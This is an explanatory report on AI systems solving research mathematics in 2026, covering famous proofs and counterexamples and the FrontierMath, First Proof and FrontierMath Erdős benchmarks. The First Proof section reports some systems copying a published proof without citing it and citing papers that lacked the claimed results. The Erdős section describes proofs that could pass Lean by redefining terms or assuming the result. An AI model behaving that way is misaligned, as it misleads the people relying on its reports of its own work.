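Erdős conjectured that u(n) = n^(1+o(1)), where u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ greater than 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

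The question was 80 years old and Erdős had worded it exactly, so the model didn't have to choose or formulate it. But the wording pointed towards the wrong answer. Forecasters had often listed this risk as a way research differs from contests, and the system coped with it. Litt called the result autonomous, so people seem to have contributed little to the argument. Their main contribution came afterwards, when nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

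Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* cites the disproof as an example of AI combining ideas from different areas of mathematics in a new way. This combination, which was not a new theory, is close to what Bessis expected from the Overhang.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point of space to a new point, whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map keeps nearby points separate. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map keeps all points separate, and another polynomial map reverses it. This is easy to prove in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich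 Keller extended it to every dimension in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians later announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} u^3 z + y^2 u\,(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x u^2 z + 3x y^2 (4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z \end{pmatrix}$$

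The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in the proof-checking language Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared the same day. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

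Blind search would have been very unlikely to find this map. The Jacobian determinant of three general polynomials of degree seven has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must cancel, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao explains why the cancellation happens in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. His explanation builds on one that others found after the announcement, and it starts with multiplying polynomials.

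The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, so multiplication sends three pairs of factors to the same cubic. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so near any one of those pairs it's still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Once a further condition has fixed the scale of the factors, multiplication merges distant pairs but keeps nearby ones apart, which the conjecture ruled out. The remaining task is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that a polynomial change of variables can turn into ordinary space and back. Tao confirmed by calculation that such a slice exists, but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

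People chose the problem, since Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested it to Alpöge. How much Alpöge contributed to the search is less clear, because nobody had published details of his prompts when Monash Lens reported the result. Tao's account uses only old ingredients, but the model may have followed a different route. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Here people supplied much of the "why" within days, because the counterexample fits on a few lines.

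### The local smoothing conjecture

A ring-shaped ripple moving inwards can pile up into a high peak at its centre, even if it started out low and smooth. The peak lasts only a moment, so a wave is much less peaked on average over a short period than at its most extreme instant. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, quantifies this difference.

Mathematicians measure the size of a wave by averaging its p-th power, and a larger p gives more weight to peaks. To keep this average under control at a single instant in d dimensions, they have to assume that the starting wave has a certain amount of extra smoothness, which they count in derivatives:

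$$(d-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{p}\right)$$

The conjecture is that averaging over time as well reduces this smoothness requirement by almost 1/p if p is at least 2d/(d − 1). In the plane with p = 4, the requirement at a single instant is a quarter of a derivative and the reduction is almost a quarter, so almost no extra smoothness is needed.

OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models found a proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day, and that it published both versions on 26 October. The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle in every direction, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

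Unlike the two disproofs, this result could not have come from a single clever example, because its proof has to cover every wave in every dimension. Gangloff had written in August that nearly all the headline results of autonomous AI were examples or constructions, and this one is neither. But people posed the conjecture, and their theory connected it to the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, which is much of why it matters.

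A Lean proof is good evidence that the theorem is true, but almost no evidence about whether its method is new. A person can also check one without understanding it, as Neal McBurnett (2026) describes in *After the heroes*. He downloaded every Lean proof in OpenAI's bulk release of mathematical papers and checked that they were internally consistent, but said he hadn't understood any of them. The release contained 706 significant results, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, so experts studying any one proof had hundreds of others to digest.

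### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and a standard method extends it to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 says that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x, written π(x), can stray from a smooth estimate, Li(x). The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards,

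$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had attracted him since his student days. By his account, reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a good number theorist and a model can do together, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone.

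*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who pointed out another difference from the earlier results. Until then, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. That explanation is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem.

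The Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking it independently by compiling every file, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and having Lean's core checker go through every file again. A second, independently written checker also found no errors. He also explained why the formal theorems express what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already done some of the groundwork for this by writing a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's main library.

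Mathematicians had barely begun to digest the proof. In April, Bessis had imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and mathematicians struggling to explain to the public why this wasn't a defeat. The real proof came after seven months and was more than eight times as long. By 25 November there was a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked, but the shorter program didn't explain the proof either. His reader's guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". By Tao's rule of thumb, the proof wasn't yet ready to publish.

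### Whether AI had built new theory

In July 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI had so far applied known techniques but had not built new theory. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian counterexample are consistent with that judgment. The autumn proofs were a harder test of it, because many mathematicians had expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new tools. Tao said in March that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas.

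Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He isn't a mathematician, and his comparison of proofs relies on automatic analysis of text and code. Rubinstein's guide partly supports his view, because it presents the argument in the style of classical analytic number theory and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. But the proof also constructs special objects that the guide has to introduce, and any of these might turn out to be a useful new concept. Williams thought the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

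Epoch AI's judgement therefore probably still held in early December, but only in the sense that nobody had identified a new theory in these proofs. It had become much less informative. In July, it was natural to read the judgement as a limit on which problems AI could solve. By December, it was at least possible that known techniques, combined in ways no person had tried, were enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics. If so, Tao's second possibility, a new connection, was correct, and Bessis was right about the size of the Overhang.

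AI had shown that it could find proofs and counterexamples for statements that people had failed to settle for decades, including statements most experts believed to be true. It could also turn very long arguments into computer-checkable form. These four successes don't show how often it fails. Explaining proofs was a weakness, at least for the longest one, where the best available guide was unfinished even with AI help.

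There was less evidence about forming conjectures. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a growing ability to guess the answers to very complex questions without anything like a proof, but somebody still has to ask the question. Before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic reported the closest case to a model finding its own result. Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and failed to settle it, but proved something else about the zeta function, offered to write it up and recommended that a number theorist check it. The result was a by-product of a question that people had chosen, though a lot of human research begins the same way.

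Choosing questions and building theory remained essentially untested. People had posed all four problems, the most recent 35 years earlier. Mathematicians at a Stanford symposium reached a rough consensus that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter were still human work, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. Gangloff suggests that some kinds of invention are out of reach in principle for systems that only recombine existing ideas. He accepts that his description of current systems is a conjecture, and the autumn results make it less safe to rely on. The lack of AI-built theories may also partly reflect what people have asked for, since a famous conjecture gives a company a public target with a clear test of success, and a new theory offers neither. Even a good theory might take years to recognise, because much of its value depends on what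 other mathematicians build with it.

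## Research-level test problems with known answers

The famous proofs of 2026 are successes that somebody chose to announce, so they are weak evidence of how often AI fails. To get a success rate, a tester has to choose the problems in advance and count the failures too. Two projects did this with research-level mathematics. FrontierMath checks only final answers, while First Proof has expert mathematicians referee whole proofs. Both use private or unpublished problems that a person has already solved, which puts them between an olympiad and open research.

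### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath with more than 70 mathematicians and introduced it in late 2024. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI kept all but 12 of the problems private (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The easiest are at about the level of an advanced undergraduate. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and those in Tier 4 can take experts weeks (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

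FrontierMath is a closed-answer benchmark, meaning a program can mark it against known answers. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, usually a whole number or a formula. It can run code while it works and use up to a million tokens. An answer earns one point if it matches and nothing otherwise, however good the reasoning.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark. This became controversial when, after the company announced a high score for its o3 model, it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20.

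A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy should do worse on those 20 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 and 7 of the 28. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (52%) than on the others (42%), but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

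There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but it could have trained heavily on problems of the same style. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that short, automatically gradable answers are well suited to reinforcement learning.

### From 2% to 98% on Tier 4

Tier 4 dates from July 2025. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI as saying that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026, and scores on the revised version appear in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

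| System | Version of the test | Tier 4 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 2% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% | *AI co-mathematician* |
| GPT-5.5 | Revised | about 75% | The Decoder |
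| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 98% | OpenAI |

The revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 means it missed one. That month it also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Some of the rise came from changes in the test conditions. Network faults affected eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out of tokens. Google's system had no token limit.

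On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. So 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems were faulty. If all 19 faults had caused the grading program to reject the correct answer, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62% on that tier.

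Some of the faults were probably milder than that, but Epoch AI found in January 2026 that it had misworded one of the public problems, and that several models had correctly solved the problem as worded. The early scores are therefore probably too low, and the jump from 48% to about 75% reflects a better test as well as better models. Comparisons between models on the same version are safer, since the models faced the same faults.

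By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that even very many further attempts would leave the total below 70%. Only about 58% of the problems turned out to have no errors that needed fixing, so a good part of this apparent ceiling may have come from errors in the test rather than limits of the models.

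Traders on the prediction market Manifold also expected much less than 98%. In May 2026, before the revision, they gave a 57% chance in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* that the year's best score would be between 60% and 80%, and a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. The market's rules allow for an updated version of comparable difficulty, so the outcome seems to fall in the range they gave a 4% chance. The traders underestimated progress, as forecasters did with MATH in 2021. Their error is partly excusable, because 90% may not have been achievable on the test as it stood in May.

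### Right answers by other routes

A model can reach a correct answer without doing the mathematics the problem's author had in mind, most simply by guessing from small cases. For example, if a problem asks for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers, a short program gives 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the first few sums, and a model that recognises the squares can answer 1,000,000 without proving anything. FrontierMath problems are far harder, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) mentions that Epoch AI asked for them to be "guessproof". Contributors differed in how strictly they followed this rule, which a proof-based test doesn't need.

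GPT-5.4 Pro used a different shortcut to solve a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. It apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The rules allow web searches, so this wasn't cheating, and finding a forgotten paper is a valuable research skill. But this solution isn't evidence that the model could do the work the author thought the problem required.

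The clearest warning about FrontierMath scores came in early 2025 from o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI reported that the model solved 20% of the problems within eight tries, and 32% when it could use Python. A former IMO silver medallist then tried the public version and found no recent IMO problem it could solve. On a monthly Hungarian school contest, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader would.

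In one of the contest problems o3-mini failed, the task is to decide whether a grasshopper jumping on the positive whole numbers can land on every number exactly once while using every jump length exactly once. The answer is yes. To reach the smallest unvisited number, the grasshopper first jumps to a very distant number and then back, so that both jumps are longer than any before. To use the smallest unused length, it jumps to another distant number and then makes a jump of that length. Repeating these two steps eventually covers every number and every length. Several 14- and 15-year-olds solved the problem, while o3-mini kept getting even the yes-or-no answer wrong.

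A person who could solve a third of FrontierMath would be very unlikely to fail at all of this. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI let the model reason for far longer than the public could, and Epoch AI measured only 11% with its own setup. The format probably explains much of the rest, because a model can reach the right number through an argument full of gaps that would invalidate a proof.

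In Tier 3, then the hardest tier, o3-mini solved 28% of the problems, only slightly below its overall rate. The gap should have been larger if difficulty for people had mattered much. More likely, each tier contained a similar share of problems that a machine happened to be able to solve by an easy route.

Epoch AI's lead mathematician had expected o3 to win IMO gold easily because it had scored about 25% on the research-level benchmark. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google won gold that July, but public models still scored below 40% on the IMO problems. The olympiad required sound proofs, a separate skill that the benchmark didn't measure, so for language models it wasn't simply an easier exam to pass first.

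### First Proof

First Proof requires proofs. In February 2026, its 11 founders published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, and they kept the solutions encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a main theorem. As Abouzaid and colleagues point out, recognising that a particular lemma is the crucial step takes significant effort, and the founders had already done that work.

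Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, and Google's Aletheia seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the models together solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least partially. Litt, who wasn't involved, noted that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The best public models had solved two in the founders' own tests, and a week of public effort with elaborate scaffolds added only one more. The organisers couldn't verify how much people had helped, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the later rounds.

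For the second batch, in May and June, First Proof ran the systems itself. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors that a specialist could be trusted to fix without another review. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

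One of these problems concerns coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. For which values of p is the total weight of the heads at least p, with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

$$P(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \cdots + a_nx_n \ge p) \ge p$$

Each a is a coin's weight, and each x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The probability of that is 0.352, less than 0.4, so the inequality fails.

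The mathematicians who contributed the problem suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect it to a conjecture from another part of combinatorics. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that mostly used GPT-5.5 Pro, missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that appears to be new. The referees passed this answer. This problem is much closer to ordinary research than a FrontierMath problem is, because the known answer was incomplete and the system found a different partial answer.

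A problem's difficulty for people was again a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Larry Guth, a geometer at MIT, had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Another problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, had taken three specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

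Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz adapted his problem from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which he had worked on for about four years before solving it. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new version fairly quickly. Three systems solved it by translating that proof, and two of them didn't cite his paper. One copied parts line by line, including the labels on the points. The referees still passed all three because the rules prioritized mathematical correctness. The same systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

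The third batch followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages and penalties for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reported that a new version of ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. First Proof counts both results as two problems better than in June. Every problem was solved by at least one system. However, both the problems and the marking had changed since June, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) is right to warn against pooling the two batches into one success rate.

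Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, scored 35 points on the 2026 IMO problems in Cline's test, six more than gold required. The entrant that failed in First Proof was a system built on this model. It cost about $2,000 to run, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. Cline's test was generous, and a better scaffold might have helped Kimi K3 in October, but these details alone are unlikely to explain the gap between a gold-level score and no solved problems. In this case, a gold-level score was a very weak indicator of whether the model could prove a working mathematician's lemma.

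### Why mathematicians still had work to do

GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4 by September, and a growing share of First Proof's problems were being solved too. But both tests use questions that somebody has already chosen, stated correctly and found to have a manageable solution. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving results, and they had no concrete proposal for measuring either.

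Success rates also drop sharply when nobody knows the answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 but none of FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved questions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a larger example. In October, OpenAI released 372 families of results from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, or roughly one family for every eleven attempts. About half were unverified at release. That is a remarkable amount of mathematics, but the rate is far below 98%. The difference is unsurprising because a benchmark can include only problems its writers have solved, while well-known open problems are usually ones that nobody who tried could solve.

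A proof that passes may also need more work before others can use it. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil was the best system in the test, but referees gave a third of its solutions negative average scores for exposition.

An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, when the best reported Tier 4 score was about 48%. The unreleased model might have scored higher, and the faulty problems were still holding scores down, but a forecaster waiting for Tier 4 to be solved first would have been too late. On 1 September, Epoch AI announced a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, with 68 problems that were still open (Epoch AI's *AI in math*).

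## Unsolved problems as a test

Companies rarely say how many open problems their models attempted before solving the famous ones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published in August, presents ten results from an unreleased model. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had attempted without success. Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the model had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. The announcement could have looked the same if the model had tried only 20, a success rate of 50%.

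In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss this and other complaints Tao made in 2026 about the evidence from famous successes. Companies often also omit the cost and the amount of human guidance, and part of the solution may already be in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

Setting a list of problems in advance and having every model attempt it on the same terms deals with most of these complaints. If the problems are also unsolved, a model can't have memorised the answers, as it could have on FrontierMath's closed-answer tiers. Solutions are hard to mark without an answer key, but a test can ask for an object that a program can check, or for a proof in Lean.

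### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI used the first approach in a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began in early 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. One problem was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 150 million simple steps. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so nobody can find a solution by trying them all.

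Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four tiers, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines roughly as follows:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It settles a question at least ten years old that at least two teams have worked on |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were this good |
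| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that the proposers of the first 14 problems also guessed how long the best-qualified person, working full time, would need to have an even chance of solving each one. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, though many proposers said their figures might be no better than noise.

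The benchmark shows which kinds of problem AI can solve, but it doesn't produce a success rate. Epoch AI gives each leading model four attempts at each problem and retires a problem once somebody solves it, so later models face a different list. Epoch AI also guessed that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, because a program can check a grid but can't confirm that no such grid exists. A perfect system might therefore solve as few as 30 of the 50. Litt wrote in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

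The first solution came in March 2026, when two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed the problem in 2019 and had since tried several times to solve it, without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to publish the solution.

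In July, however, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. In March it had removed another problem that AI had solved, because no solution would have been publishable in its own right. Both decisions may be correct, since the Brian–Larson conjecture was less than ten years old. But in both cases people downgraded a test after a machine had passed it, which the tiers were partly meant to prevent.

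Solutions to two much better-known problems followed in August. Three people at Anthropic, working with Claude, found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally credited the AI. Another group solved a problem in the major-advance tier by finding a polynomial whose roots have a rare kind of symmetry called M23. One of its members said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that the AI didn't solve alone. It applied the label to several problems.

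### Why Erdős problems are an uneven yardstick

Paul Erdős posed so many questions that people often use them as an informal test of AI. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. The standard they set varies, because some had occupied specialists for decades while others had attracted almost no attention. Bloom says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure until his website made them popular, and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their fields.

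AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that an open-source library then had in Lean, and resolved nine, or 2.5%. This is a real success rate because the number of failures is known. However, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, the library's statements included separate parts of the same problem and easier variants. The nine came from seven problems, of which the system unambiguously settled four. For one of the other three, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. Volunteers also chose which problems to put into Lean without selecting for mathematical interest, so the 2.5% is weak evidence of how AI would do on problems that mathematicians care about.

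### The 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős

For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026. The solution to each had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. He set no upper limit on difficulty. One of his choices is the conjecture that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

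The list contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so unlike in Open Problems, it can still succeed when a conjecture is false. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can use algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet.

A model could pass Lean's check without solving the problem, either by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial or by assuming the result. A separate program therefore rebuilds each proof from scratch, confirms that the statement and every definition it uses match Epoch AI's own copy, and rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

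A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the two best scores in Cline's olympiad test, so a model can get a near-perfect IMO result and still solve none of these conjectures.

Astra was almost certainly better at these problems than the other four models, although a difference of two problems out of 68 could easily be luck on its own. Epoch AI later gave Astra more attempts at the same two conjectures, and it solved them in all ten, while the other models had failed at both. For those models, a score of zero after 68 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of a few per cent.

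In further attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra solved three more conjectures. One of them, problem 1 on Bloom's site, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

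Another was the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every possible tree with k points, provided n is at least k. Astra's proof is short enough to outline:

1. Suppose the network has m lines. Write down its n points in every possible order, and in each order count the points joined to the first one. Each line contributes (n − 1)! to the total from each of its two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
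2. Suppose the network contains no copy of some particular tree with k points. An argument by induction shows that the total is then at most (k − 2)n!.
3. It follows that 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more lines must therefore contain the tree.

In over sixty years, people had proved many special cases without finding this argument. The problem turned out to have a surprisingly simple solution, as Bloom had warned some of the problems he chose might.

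### How the rate depends on money, repetition and Lean

Even with a fixed list of problems, the 3% score depends on the budget as well as the model. In the official run, Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, because OpenAI hadn't published the new ones. Attempts that reached the $300 limit by this count had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during that run for $405, and Epoch AI excluded the solution because it exceeded the limit. With a limit of $405, the score would have been 4%.

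Adamczewski and Bloom published the cost of every successful attempt, so the score can be estimated at different cost limits. The middle column of this table uses the share of Astra's attempts that succeeded within each limit. The last column counts every conjecture Astra solved at least once within the limit.

| Limit per attempt | Expected number solved, one attempt each | Solved in at least one attempt |
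|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | 1 |
| $200 | 1.2 | 2 |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2 |
| $700 | 2.9 | 5 |

These estimates are rough because a model told it had only $100 would have worked differently, and some failed attempts may have stopped before reaching $700. Still, much of the rise from two solutions to five came from repeated attempts. Astra solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in one of three attempts. At that rate, one attempt has a 33% chance of success, and three have a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70).

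Repeated attempts didn't help with most of the list. Epoch AI tried 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If the average chance of success had been as high as 2%, the probability of that would have been only about 3%. For most of these conjectures, spending more on the same model in the same way would probably have been a waste.

Failed attempts also account for nearly all the cost. Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Counting only the successful attempts would understate the cost by a factor of more than 40. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on five solutions, about $44,000 each. By comparison, First Proof got seven correct proofs from GPT-6 Astra for $36 in October, on questions that mathematicians had already answered.

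Part of that gap arises because FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs in Lean, while First Proof accepts ordinary written ones. Formalizing an argument in Lean can take more work than finding it. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary language. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model with a $300 budget could find a proof like this and still score zero because it couldn't formalize the proof within that budget.

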